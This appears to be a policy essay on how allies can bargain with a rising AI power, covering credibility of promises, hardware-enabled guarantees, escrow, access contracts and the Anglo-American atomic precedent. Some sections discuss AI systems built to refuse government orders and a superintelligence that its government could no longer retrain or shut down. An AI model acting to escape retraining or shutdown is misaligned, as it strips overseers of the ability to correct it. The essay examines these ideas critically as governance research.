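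A penalty smaller than 100 can be enough to prevent an attack when the rival is uncertain about the leader's intentions or the technology. Even without any signal, the rival in this example attacks only if it thinks the leader is more than 25% likely to be aggressive, because a 25% chance of losing 80 is no worse than the certain loss of 20 from attacking. Now suppose the leader is certainly aggressive, but has only a 20% chance of gaining an advantage worth 100 to exploit, and will otherwise have one worth 25. If the rival would lose 80 either way, a penalty of 30 restrains the leader in four cases out of five. The rival's expected loss then falls from 80 to 16, so it no longer has a reason to accept a loss of 20 by attacking.

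The problem gets worse if the leader's intentions can change. Patell and Guest show that if a restrained leader may turn aggressive with probability p, the rival holds back only if p is no more than c/V_B, which is again 25% here. This limit applies only if the penalty is too small to stop the new government. A penalty of 100 deters a government that values domination at 100, whether it was aggressive from the start or became so later, but it would not deter a successor that values domination at 150.

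### How people judge such signals

Quek tested all four signals on 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

| Signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
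| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When costs were small, only reducible costs made the threat clearly more believable. High sunk costs also made it more believable, while installment costs had a weak effect. Politicians seem to react to some of the same signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that tied hands and sunk costs each affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a leader's resolve.

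Both studies concern threats, so they provide little evidence about promises of restraint. If people judge promises the same way, a leader could reassure others through large sunk spending, even though the model predicts that such spending should reassure nobody. An ally would be wise to give more weight to what the leader would lose by breaking its word than to what it has already spent.

Damage to reputation alone is also unlikely to be a large enough penalty to hold an AI leader to its promises. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, note that many studies find some political harm to governments that back down from a public threat, but there is less evidence that the harm is usually great enough to bind them. They suggest that a state that cannot bind itself this way commit in advance to a rule about what it will reveal. A law or an automated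 system would trigger visible actions that depend on how willing the state later is to fight, while leaving it free to decide whether to do so.

Their model is about deterrence, but an AI leader could use a similar rule to warn of a change in its intentions. Patell and Guest propose that the American government monitor and audit any removal of safeguards from its AI systems, and follow a public process when it changes the rules for them. Other countries would then learn if a more aggressive government had arrived, which would help them if they could still respond, but these measures would not stop that government.

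Patell and Guest propose several other measures. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could require fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and covert action. Congress could also insist on being consulted before any first strike, though presidents have often used force without asking, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. Each measure is weak alone, and some could backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons, for instance, might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

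### AI systems that refuse

A leader could also try to make the forbidden action impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One version uses model specifications, developers' documents describing how their AI systems should behave. A specification could require a system to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help attack them, even if the government orders it to.

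Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi have proposed "treaty-following AI". As *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes it, an AI agent would generally obey its user but refuse any action that violated a named treaty. Before acting, it would spend some computing time checking whether its plan was legal. The proposal assumes that an AI system can judge this correctly and will act on its judgment, which *Mind The Gap* identifies as a technical gap.

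Developers can't yet make refusals fully reliable, and other countries would find it hard to check them. Those countries would need to know that the systems they could see had the promised limits and that the leader wasn't hiding others. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its refusals cheaply, so an inspection proves little about the model in use days later. Governments would have strong reasons to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks.

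Successor systems create another gap, because a model that refuses to attack anyone could still help build one that doesn't refuse. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to help only with successors that keep the same limits. This would be even harder to achieve, and it would be dangerous if the original limits contained a mistake, since people might be unable to correct it.

How much the leader gives up depends on how strict the limits are. A peaceful government would lose little from a ban on planning invasions. But a system that does ordinary research may invent things that the armed forces can use without its help. A guarantee without loopholes would have to restrict much of that research, including work that would benefit everyone. A sentence about sovereignty in a model specification has some value as a statement of policy, but it is far from a guarantee.

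### Limits built into chips

Rules in hardware would be harder to change than rules in software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a design in which each AI chip carries a second, tamper-resistant processor. This processor could report what the chip was doing or block computations that broke an agreed rule.

If the chips only report, a government can stop the reports at any time. If the chips enforce rules, the participants can set them to accept new rules only when all or most of the participating states have signed the change. A state could then leave the agreement only gradually, by making unrestricted chips, which would give the others warning and time to react. Aarne and Petrie point out that no country can currently make advanced chips by itself. The allies that supply lithography machines and memory could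 therefore slow the leader's exit for as long as it needed those supplies.

Someone would have to ensure that the chips did what their makers claimed. Aarne and Petrie suggest having rival blocs each supply a processor, so that neither could exploit a hidden weakness in its own. They also propose taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this test would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10%, and a single altered device may be enough to steal a powerful model. The inspections would be much better at stopping a large secret training project than one theft. Chips also can't easily separate harmful work from harmless work, because the harm often depends on what people do with the result.

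Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that such chips might support. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead as long as it doesn't threaten other states' security. A balance-of-power guarantee stops the leader from getting too far ahead, perhaps by limiting its computing power or making it share its best models. Leaders would much prefer the first. Countries falling behind may want the second, and they have reason to demand it early because they will be in a weaker position if the first turns out not to be enough.

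One form of sharing that would suit allies particularly well is for the leader to place a model on protected chips in an ally's own data centre. The ally could use the model privately but not copy it, and the leader could not take it back. This would have prevented much of the disruption of June 2026, but it covers only the models already delivered. Aarne and Petrie think a rule that forced the leader to share each new model would be difficult to build into chips without a trusted third party. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology for the whole approach could take several years to develop.

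### Assets in escrow

Escrow is the most direct form of reducible cost. The leader hands money or other assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. Escrow doesn't depend on voters caring about foreigners, and the third party can confirm that it holds the assets, which is much easier than inspecting an AI system. It may still be hard to prove that the leader has broken its promise.

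Patell and Guest see three problems with a deposit. If the leader gets it back on a fixed date, the leader can wait until then. A deposit large enough to matter may be politically impossible, and it may look small after a few years of rapid growth. An aggressive leader might also take the deposit back by force.

One proposal is to use AI chips as the deposit. The United States would place many of them in a country where it has little control and keep using them remotely. The host could keep or disable them if the United States broke its word. Because the chips would stay in use, they could remain abroad indefinitely, which solves the problem of timing, and the arrangement would cost the leader far less than locking up money. The leader would give up some security, however. Chips also become more useful as AI improves, unlike a fixed sum of money, but newer ones soon overtake them. The leader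 would have to keep adding chips for losing the deposit to remain a serious loss, and it could stop adding them once it was strong enough.

Davidson's essay for Forethought goes further and includes a proposal to structure the deal so that withdrawing access would put American data centres at risk.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets after a first strike. Both would have to recognise an attack correctly while governments on either side tried to fool them. The United States could also build new weapons and AI systems without these restrictions. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such mechanisms today.

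### A superintelligence that protects other states

Davidson treats this kind of guarantee as the fallback if middle powers can't stay economically and militarily strong. They would use their remaining influence to demand that any American superintelligence refuse to help overpower them. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else, but it could not attack the middle powers or interfere in their governments. Davidson suggests that the superintelligence could also ensure that they keep equal access to the best AI.

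On the optimistic view, the United States would give up only conquests it doesn't want, and other countries would cooperate with it in return. But Davidson also gives a strong argument against the idea. For the promise to be binding, the American government would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or destroy the computers it runs on. In effect, the government would permanently hand political and military power to an AI system.

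Verification would be just as demanding. Even an inspector who had watched every step of the system's training would have to judge whether the American government, with its army and its other AI systems, could defeat the system. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. Davidson thinks the most realistic path is a gradual transfer of control, with no clear point at which people could no longer take it back. Allies would then not know when the promise had become binding, and they might give up their bargaining power too soon.

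### AI as the enforcer

*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay whose title refers to the danger of war between a rising power and an established one, is more hopeful. Its central idea, which it credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, is that AI systems could enforce agreements between rival states. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. Rival states have never trusted an institution with enough force to do the same, but the essay suggests that an AI system in control of weapons might follow agreed rules indefinitely.

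If such an enforcer existed, it would remove the commitment problem. The two states in the earlier worked example could have kept to a split of 65 to 35 and avoided war.

Each side would have to believe that the enforcer was neutral. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that the two sides' AI systems could jointly train a new one, inspect each other's weights or keep shared custody of them. It concedes that one side could sabotage the joint system and that inspecting weights doesn't show how a model will behave, but argues that the sides need only enough certainty to make a deal better than the alternative. This is reasonable, since governments sign treaties they can't fully verify, but there is little practical experience to support it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that today's AI agents have trouble making credible commitments to one another, and that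 researchers have barely studied contracts that agents negotiate and carry out themselves.

The more serious problem is timing. *Freeing Thucydides* itself says that faster change usually makes commitment problems worse, and that one state might gain a decisive advantage before the technology is ready. A reader's comment on the essay adds that rising stakes could lead to war first. Once the leader is sure of winning and others can no longer do it serious harm, it also no longer has a strong reason to accept an enforcer.

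The terms of a settlement would matter to allies as much as its date. According to the essay, a settlement would reflect who held power when the parties made it. An ally with little to offer by then would get a small share, which the enforcer would protect permanently. So an ally can't sensibly give up anything valuable today in the hope of such a settlement.

### What carries over to allies

Unlike an adversary, which may fear destruction, an ally has more reason to fear being neglected or pressured into concessions. Leicht said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that most countries without frontier models will by default bear the risks of AI and get few of the benefits.

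This makes some promises easier to secure. If squeezing an ally were worth 10 to the leader, rather than the 100 from dominating a rival, a penalty of 15 would be enough to deter it. Lost sales and distrust among other allies might amount to that much. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Voters might be less forgiving if the victim were an ally, but this is a guess. Foreign opinion would also matter less once the United States no longer needed much from abroad.

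A broken promise to an ally is also harder to prove than an invasion, because the leader can explain a delayed model as a safety precaution and a higher price as the result of scarce chips. If the ally could prove only half of all breaches, the expected penalty would be 7.5 when the stated penalty is 15. That is less than the 10 the leader gains from a breach, so the stated penalty would have to be at least 20. An ally can test the service it receives and compare it with what American customers get, but it can't see the models that American firms use only in-house.

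The leader also has less reason to offer anything to an ally than to a rival. In the model, a restrained leader accepts a sunk or installment cost only up to the harm that the other side could do. A nuclear-armed rival can do enormous harm, while an ally that withheld supplies might do 5 units of harm. The ally would do better to ask for a penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its word, because a leader that intends to keep its promise doesn't expect to face the penalty.

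The technical guarantees mostly forbid certain actions, which protects an ally's independence but doesn't secure its access to AI. A model that refuses to attack Japan may still be unavailable to Japanese customers, and no refusal rule can make the leader keep supplying new models. This is one reason for an ally to prefer payment before the power shift.

Changes of government are as much of a problem for allies as for rivals. Under the revisable exemptions of June 2026, even the same government could change its mind without breaking a promise. But allies may not need a permanent guarantee. A country that wants access only until it has an adequate system of its own could settle for a guarantee of a few years, backed by a penalty large enough for the promise to survive one election.

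## What deals can an ally rationally accept now?

An ally can test any offer by asking what it would still hold if the leader broke its word the day after the power shift. It should count that part at full value and discount the rest by the chance that the leader delivers it. Let K be the value of what the ally would keep, P the value of everything else if the leader delivers, and h the chance that it does. If the ally can expect W by refusing, it should accept when

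K + hP > W.

W includes the value of any bargaining power that the ally would keep by saying no.

The rule follows from Powell's limit on credible promises. K is what the declining side keeps even after a breach, which is today's value plus the part of later value that the rising side can't take. Promises beyond K are worth nothing in the model. Real governments sometimes keep such promises, to protect their reputation or because nobody bothers to change an arrangement that works. The factor h allows for this, and when h is zero the rule reduces to Powell's condition.

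In the earlier example of a relationship worth 1 a year, the leader's best credible offer was 1.45, and a strong ally could lock in 2.0 by breaking away. Suppose the leader also promises that ally 20% of the value in every later year. If the leader keeps its word, the deal is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the ally. If it doesn't, the ally gets only 1.45, so the other 1.35 depends on the promise. Since signing means giving up 2.0, the ally should sign only if it thinks the leader is more than about 41% likely to keep its word.

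An ally can easily overestimate the value of promised future access. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that access ends for good. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent access is then worth about 5.3 years' supply, instead of the 10 it would be worth if it were certain to continue. The first ten years account for 88% of that value, so an ally shouldn't concede much more for permanent access than for a ten-year term.

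The leader is also most likely to withhold access when access is most valuable. Suppose access is worth 10 in a calm world and 100 in a computing shortage, and the two are equally likely. If the leader would deliver 90% of the time in the calm world but 30% of the time in the shortage, the promise is worth 19.5. Multiplying the average value of access by the average chance of delivery gives 33, which is far too high. In a February 2026 essay on importing AI, Leicht describes how exporters might move scarce computing power to their own training runs or domestic customers and blame shortages that no contract covers.

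### What the leader can pay in advance

The rule favours front-loaded deals, which give the ally things it can keep before the shift happens. But allies most want access to models that nobody has built yet. As Leicht points out, a country can't stockpile AI capability as it can oil. The leader can provide only money, processors, trained staff and today's models in advance.

Most of what the leader can hand over up front loses value as everyone else's AI improves. Suppose up-to-date access is worth 10 a year, or 100 in total. A delivery of processors and model weights might provide the full 10 in the first year and then lose a third of its usefulness every year, which makes it worth 25 in total. The other 75 still depends on later deliveries. Money keeps its value better and can pay for alternatives, but it can't buy a model that the leader refuses to license.

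Delivering everything in advance also moves some of the risk to the leader, so the leader has its own reasons to prefer delivering in stages. An ally that already has its processors might stop supplying memory or lithography machines, and its voters could force it to. Leicht notes in *Forging a Pax Silica* that officials can agree on technology deals quietly while AI makes up perhaps 1% of an ally's economy, but would find them much harder to defend once it makes up 20%.

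### Exchange in small steps

Suppose that in each step the ally delivers supplies worth 10 to the leader, and the leader then provides access that costs it 4. If the leader withheld access, it would save 4 once but lose a net gain of 6 in every later step. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth 54, so the leader provides access. If the ally had handed over all the supplies at the start, the leader would lose no future supplies by withholding access.

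This protection weakens as the leader finds substitutes for the ally's supplies. In the example, the leader keeps delivering only while those supplies are worth more than about 4.4 a step. If their value falls to 4.2, the leader's future gains are worth only 1.8, so it does better to keep the 4 and stop delivering.

A step-by-step exchange is harder to sustain when both sides know the end date than when they don't. In the final step the leader has nothing to lose by cheating, so the ally won't deliver. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier step, so in theory the exchange never starts. Uncertainty about the date helps, because a leader that cheated too early would lose several more profitable steps.

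Leicht sees American reshoring as a threat of this kind. Washington tells allies that they can rely on a deal because it badly needs what they make, while it funds production of the same goods at home. An ally that expects the leader to stop needing its goods also has little reason to expand its factories, although the leader wants it to.

The ally should therefore sell products rather than the ability to make them. Leicht argues that if cooperation with ASML enabled American plants to build the company's most advanced machines, the Netherlands would give up its advantage. Selling ASML itself would be worse. Leicht warns in *The Delhi Gap* that governments that underestimate AI may sell such assets for a quick windfall, at a price that ignores their future value as bottlenecks.

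Customers can divide their payments most easily. EU governments buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, or 13.6% of GDP, according to Huxiu's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Brookings report. A government that buys AI services one year at a time, and renews only if it gets equal access, keeps the rest of its budget if the supplier cuts it off.

### Limits on the shift itself

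An ally can also try to make the power shift smaller. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that states never go to war if they can trade weapons and other means of winning, as well as the disputed prize, no matter how large or fast the shift would have been.

The standard bargaining model with two rounds shows what such a trade has to achieve. Two states divide a territory worth 1 in each round, and the rising state makes the offers. Let p be its chance of winning a war in the first round and c the declining state's cost of fighting. Bargaining fails if the rising state's chance in the second round will exceed

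[(1 + δ)p + (1 − δ)c]/δ.

With p at 0.3, c at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, the threshold is about 0.64. The declining state attacks if the rising state is on course for 0.8, but accepts peace if the rising state gives up enough weapons to stay at 0.64. The rising state must still hand over the whole territory in the first round, but it can expect about 0.67 from the second. War, at the same cost of 0.1, would give it 0.47, so it gains by giving up the weapons.

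A scrapped weapon stays scrapped when the government changes, unlike a promise to behave well. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of Chadefaux's examples, limited five navies and involved destroying 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority. The Authority could inspect and fine members but couldn't physically force them to obey. Chadefaux thinks it was still useful, because Germany could keep growing while France would get early warning of any attempt to rearm.

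The proof assumes that the means of winning have no other use, as with cannons, but AI processors also earn money. Chadefaux finds that when wealth and power come from the same source, war can occur again if the rising state is less patient than the declining one. The declining state then demands a large payment now, and the rising state cares too little about later rewards to make it. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. The United States seems no more likely to limit its AI industry to reassure Japan or the Netherlands.

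A state also cannot hand over knowledge and experience. Chadefaux considers this a minor problem, because knowledge helps win wars only when combined with material resources. The same is partly true of AI. Researchers need processors to use what they know, but better methods can make up for having fewer processors.

An ally loses bargaining power because the leader learns to do without it. The ally could still make more modest demands to try to slow that process without slowing AI. For instance, it could insist on joint ownership of a new memory plant, or require the leader's firms to build a fixed share of their new data centres in allied countries. In the earlier example, a modest cut in what the leader could later secure alone was enough to satisfy the stronger ally. However, the leader could later break a promise not to build a competing plant.

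### Contracts, data centres and shares

Most foreign customers now use American models through ordinary subscriptions or paid API access. Leicht considers these useless for guaranteeing a country's access, because young companies keep changing their prices and products and customers can rarely enforce the terms. Leicht proposes "compute for access" instead. The ally would help developers build data centres. In return, the developers would sign a government-backed agreement to supply the state directly and set minimum terms for private customers. OpenAI's Stargate projects with individual countries are an early version, but most are too small to supply a whole economy.

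Leicht separates three dangers that such a contract has to address: the supplier may raise its prices, ration its service or cut the customer off. Being able to switch suppliers protects well against higher prices. A country can guard against rationing by spreading its purchases over data centres in several places and building some of its own, though this is expensive. Leicht recommends preparing for a complete cut-off with secure national facilities for the most sensitive uses and a weaker allied developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback.

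Leicht called a cut-off the "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time. Four months later, Washington ordered one, then reversed it within nineteen days. The reversal gives some support to Leicht's view that cut-offs harm the exporting country, but the order also showed that a government may impose one over a dispute with its own company. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped a foreign customer, because the company had no right to deliver. Government ownership might make access even harder. Leicht warns in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* that a state-run American project might not share its models even with close intelligence partners.

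How much control an ally has over a data centre on its soil depends on who runs it and what it runs. After a breach, the ally keeps the site, the building and the grid connection. If an American firm operates the machines, it may be able to shut them down remotely. The ally could seize the processors, but it would not get a closed model's weights in usable form, updates, or replacements when the processors wore out. The June order applied to foreign users wherever the computers were.

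After a breach, the data centre is therefore worth about as much as the best model the ally can still run in it. With an open model ready and staff who know how to use it, the data centre might keep hospitals and ministries working for years. Without them, the ally would have little more than a building with a good power supply. If the data centre also serves American customers, a breach is worse for the leader because the ally could retaliate against that service. This raises h more than K.

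Shares in AI firms should gain value if the leader's firms come to dominate the world economy, which is when an ally would have the least bargaining power. They also let the leader pay today out of future profits, so it can hand over more at once. In the example, the leader's credible offer was 0.55 short of what the stronger ally could lock in. If the ally saw an 80% chance that American law would keep protecting foreign shareholders, a stake worth about 0.69 would close the gap.

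Shares in an AI company give an ally money but not access to its models, and an export order binds the company whoever owns it. Any government can buy shares in listed AI and chip firms without a deal, so a stake is a concession only if the ally gets it at a discount or couldn't otherwise buy it.

### What allied governments have signed

In September 2025, the United States and Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Japan and South Korea signed similar deals in October. All three are memoranda, which governments normally use to record intentions rather than legal obligations. Some agreements with European countries also cover defence technology, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*.

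The British memorandum was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal, so it was vulnerable from the start. In December 2025, Leicht cited reports that Washington had stopped delivering on it, apparently to win British concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy issues. Britain had no way to force the United States to deliver. In February 2026, Leicht still described the memorandum as stalled, but said it "points in exactly the right direction".

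The Pax Silica initiative, announced in December 2025, offers allies a part in American software and AI infrastructure in exchange for access to their chip industries, critical minerals and advanced manufacturing. Leicht welcomes this as a firmer basis for alliances than shared values, since an exchange that both sides need can survive elections and cultural quarrels. But it lasts only as long as the allies supply something America wants, and the power shift may change that. Pax Silica suits a country with mineral deposits better than one with a factory that the leader can copy, because the deposits can't be moved.

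Britain, Japan and South Korea each had a technology deal with Washington, but the June order still covered their citizens and companies. If the State Department's draft letter on "duplicative initiatives" does exclude joint projects among allies, members of Pax Silica would give up part of their outside option in exchange for statements of intent.

| Terms | What the ally still has after a breach | What depends on the leader |
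|---|---|---|
| Access contract with an American developer | Work already done, fees not yet paid, perhaps a claim for damages | All later service |
| Data centre run by an American firm | Site, building, grid connection | Models, updates, day-to-day operation |
| Data centre the ally owns and runs | The same, plus installed processors and open models | New processors, the best closed models |
| Shares in AI firms | Dividends already paid | Protection of foreign owners |
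| Technology Prosperity Deals | Results of finished joint research | Nearly everything else |
| Pax Silica | Plants already built, payments received | Future orders and AI access |

Under the acceptance rule, the existing agreements are worth signing if the ally gives up little in return. They don't justify giving up a chokepoint or a joint project with other allies.

### Trading industrial strengths for access

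Leicht's *Alliance Engine* (2026) proposes a larger exchange, in which American firms would supply the models and Europe would supply its factories, industrial data and engineering knowledge. Leicht, long sceptical of European talk about industrial AI, now sees it as a source of bargaining power. According to Caffarra's *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), Leicht argues that governments should encourage and subsidise joint ventures between manufacturers and American AI developers, and loosen rules on industrial data. Allies would get a share of the growth, and the developers would come to depend on them too.

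This plan asks allies to do more of what they already do well, which Leicht thinks would be much easier to sell to Germans than an attempt to build frontier models. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht described the goal as supply-chain integration across the whole alliance, with each country doing what it is good at.

In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), the competition economist Caffarra argues that integration would destroy the bargaining power it is supposed to create. To be useful in a factory, a model would need to take in the factory's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts and profit margins. Caffarra argues that the gains from a partnership go to whichever side has better alternatives, and that a factory built around one model has none. Caffarra adds that European firms had the same experience with app stores, which needed apps but had two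 million of them, while the firms had only two stores to choose from.

A simple calculation supports much of this. Suppose a leading American model adds 40 a year to a factory's output and a freely available one adds 30. Before the factory integrates the American model, the supplier can charge at most 10 a year more than it costs to run the free one. If switching after integration would cost a one-time 200, the supplier can raise that premium to 30, because at a discount factor of 0.9 avoiding the switch is worth 20 a year. The factory then keeps 10 of the 40. If the owner had designed the system so that switching cost only 50, the premium could not exceed 15. Brookings also lists portability among the things that keep dependence from becoming subordination.

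Caffarra goes too far in claiming that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. Companies regularly enforce them against each other, and a supplier that breaks one may have to pay damages. The claim is much stronger when a government orders the breach. The app-store comparison is also imperfect, because a large machine-tool maker is harder to replace than one app among millions.

Whether a trade that Leicht proposes for Europe passes the acceptance rule depends on what Europe offers. Caffarra is right about data, because the American developer keeps a copied data set forever but can withdraw its model in a day. If the developer breaches the deal, Europe keeps its factories, skilled workers and customer relationships, and the developer loses access to them. Leicht therefore has the better argument about these assets, provided that the factories can run on another model.

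A manufacturer could get much of the benefit by keeping its records on machines it controls, letting the developer's model work on them there, and testing a second model regularly. The developer might refuse, or charge more, because it also wants data for training. In that case the manufacturer should sell the data separately and ask for payment in advance.

Caffarra's remedy, a European system from processors to models, has to pass the same test. Caffarra expects Europe to lose a great deal of wealth without one. But a system that runs on American processors would still depend on the leader for replacements, and manufacturers would have to provide part of the money while possibly competing with weaker AI than their rivals use. Open models that Europe runs itself are a cheaper start, and they would also reduce what an American supplier could charge under Leicht's plan.

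## Has early bargaining with a rising friend worked before?

Britain and France each bargained with a friend that was about to become much stronger, with very different results. Britain helped the United States develop the atomic bomb during the Second World War and received promises about the postwar years. The United States stopped sharing its atomic secrets about a year after the war ended and didn't fully resume until 1958. In 1989, as Germany moved towards unification, France got it to accept a date for talks on a single European currency. Germany gave up the Deutsche Mark in 1999, more than eight years after unifying.

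### Britain's early lead

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, had worked out in the spring of 1940 that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely powerful bomb. By September 1941 the British government had decided to build one, the first government to do so. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt's chief science advisers at first wondered whether American research should continue at all.

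Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British believed they were ahead in the science and showed no enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had already argued against leaving the work to the Americans. He thought whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and he didn't want Britain to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour.

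A year later the Americans had an enormous programme, and Britain couldn't find the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join them. Britain got an agreement only in August 1943, when it had much less to offer than in 1941. The value of what it did contribute is disputed, and *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) discusses verdicts ranging from crucial to practically nil.

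### Promises for after the war

In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Britain and the United States agreed never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. They agreed to share scientific results fully, but to share information about large plants only under special arrangements. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war, because the United States was paying for most of the production.

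In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill went further by initialling a note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. It provided for full collaboration on military and commercial uses to continue after Japan's defeat, until both governments agreed to end it.

Brown reports that Roosevelt never told any member of the government about the Hyde Park promise. After Roosevelt's death in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated text, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a copy. Churchill's covering letter survives as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

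The wartime bargain still passes the acceptance rule, because Britain was right to sign even if every promise about the post-war years was worthless. Anderson had told Churchill that Britain could not build the production plants during the war, so refusing would have gained it very little. Accepting placed British scientists inside the American project, and nobody could take back what they learned there. William Penney, who worked at Los Alamos, later led development of the British bomb. If Britain made a mistake, it was turning down the joint project in 1941, though the Americans might not have honoured an earlier agreement for any longer than they honoured this one.

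### How the sharing ended

In November 1945 President Truman, the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what the phrase meant. Britain planned to build large reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history, summarises the telegrams that followed. Attlee argued that Britain had given up atomic work at home during the war and was entitled to the results. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where they gained most, and much less where Britain would gain. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping to build reactors.

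American officials also feared that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, which might upset the talks there on international control of the bomb. And they disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

Congress then settled the matter with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor. The act made passing on restricted atomic information a crime punishable by death. Senator McMahon's original bill had offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. But in February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and legislators changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

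### Uranium and the right of consent

Britain still had one strong source of leverage, its share of the uranium supply. From July 1946, Britain and the United States split new uranium ore equally, much of it from the Belgian Congo. British stocks grew far beyond what Britain could use, while the American bomb programme ran short of ore.

The wartime agreements now became a problem for the US government as well. According to State Department minutes from 1947, Dean Acheson warned the British and Canadians that Congress might have to be told about them. In November the defence secretary, James Forrestal, recorded a meeting with two leading senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, who had known about the British right of consent for some time. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told them that the government wanted to end that right and move most of Britain's 3,250 tons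 of uranium to North America. In Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Vandenberg says he would have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett failed to get these changes.

Lovett succeeded, although the British negotiators had arrived with instructions not to ship any uranium. Under the agreement of January 1948, known as the modus vivendi, Britain gave up its right of consent, let the United States have all Congolese production for two years, and drew down its own stock. In return, the two countries would exchange information in agreed areas, initially nine, as far as their laws allowed. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, told Congress that the information terms were "heavily loaded in our favor".

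On paper, Britain got very little for giving up its chokepoint. It handed over uranium ore that the Americans needed urgently, in exchange for information that they could withhold under American law. Lovett wanted, among other things, to secure enough uranium to last until new methods made the United States less dependent on imports, so Britain's bargaining power was likely to shrink anyway. A better deal might have tied each shipment to a particular delivery of information.

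But Britain might have lost a great deal by refusing, because it depended on American money and relied on American bombs for its defence. Lovett attributed the British change of mind to their reliance on the bombs. Neither he nor Forrestal recorded anyone putting Vandenberg's threat to the British. Britain also kept enough uranium for its own programme, which turned out to matter more than the right of consent.

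Attlee tried to recover something of that right in December 1950, after Truman alarmed allies by mentioning the bomb in connection with the Korean War. Truman assured Attlee that he wouldn't consider using it without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down wouldn't improve it (Jessup, 1950, *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*). The next day American officials drafted a weaker public statement, expressing only a wish to keep Britain informed. They later argued that the British should delete Truman's assurance from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

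### From the British bomb to the 1958 agreement

Ministers had secretly decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain couldn't accept an American monopoly. Brown attributes the programme to distrust of the United States, a wish to remain a great power, and fear of the Soviet Union.

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1952, but this didn't restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. A month later the United States tested a thermonuclear device, which was far more powerful, so Britain was behind again. In 1954 it decided to build its own hydrogen bomb.

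The British and American armed forces continued some cooperation. Ball (1995), in *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain*, shows that the two air forces stayed close, that the governments agreed on joint nuclear targeting in March 1954, and that the Royal Air Force received American nuclear weapons between 1955 and 1958. Ball concludes that these ties made the British more optimistic about sharing but were already making the British force subordinate to the American one.

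The breakthrough came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower proposing that they pool their efforts. In the *Declaration of Common Purpose* of 25 October, Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act (American Presidency Project, 1957). Britain had begun testing thermonuclear designs in May, and its first real success came in November.

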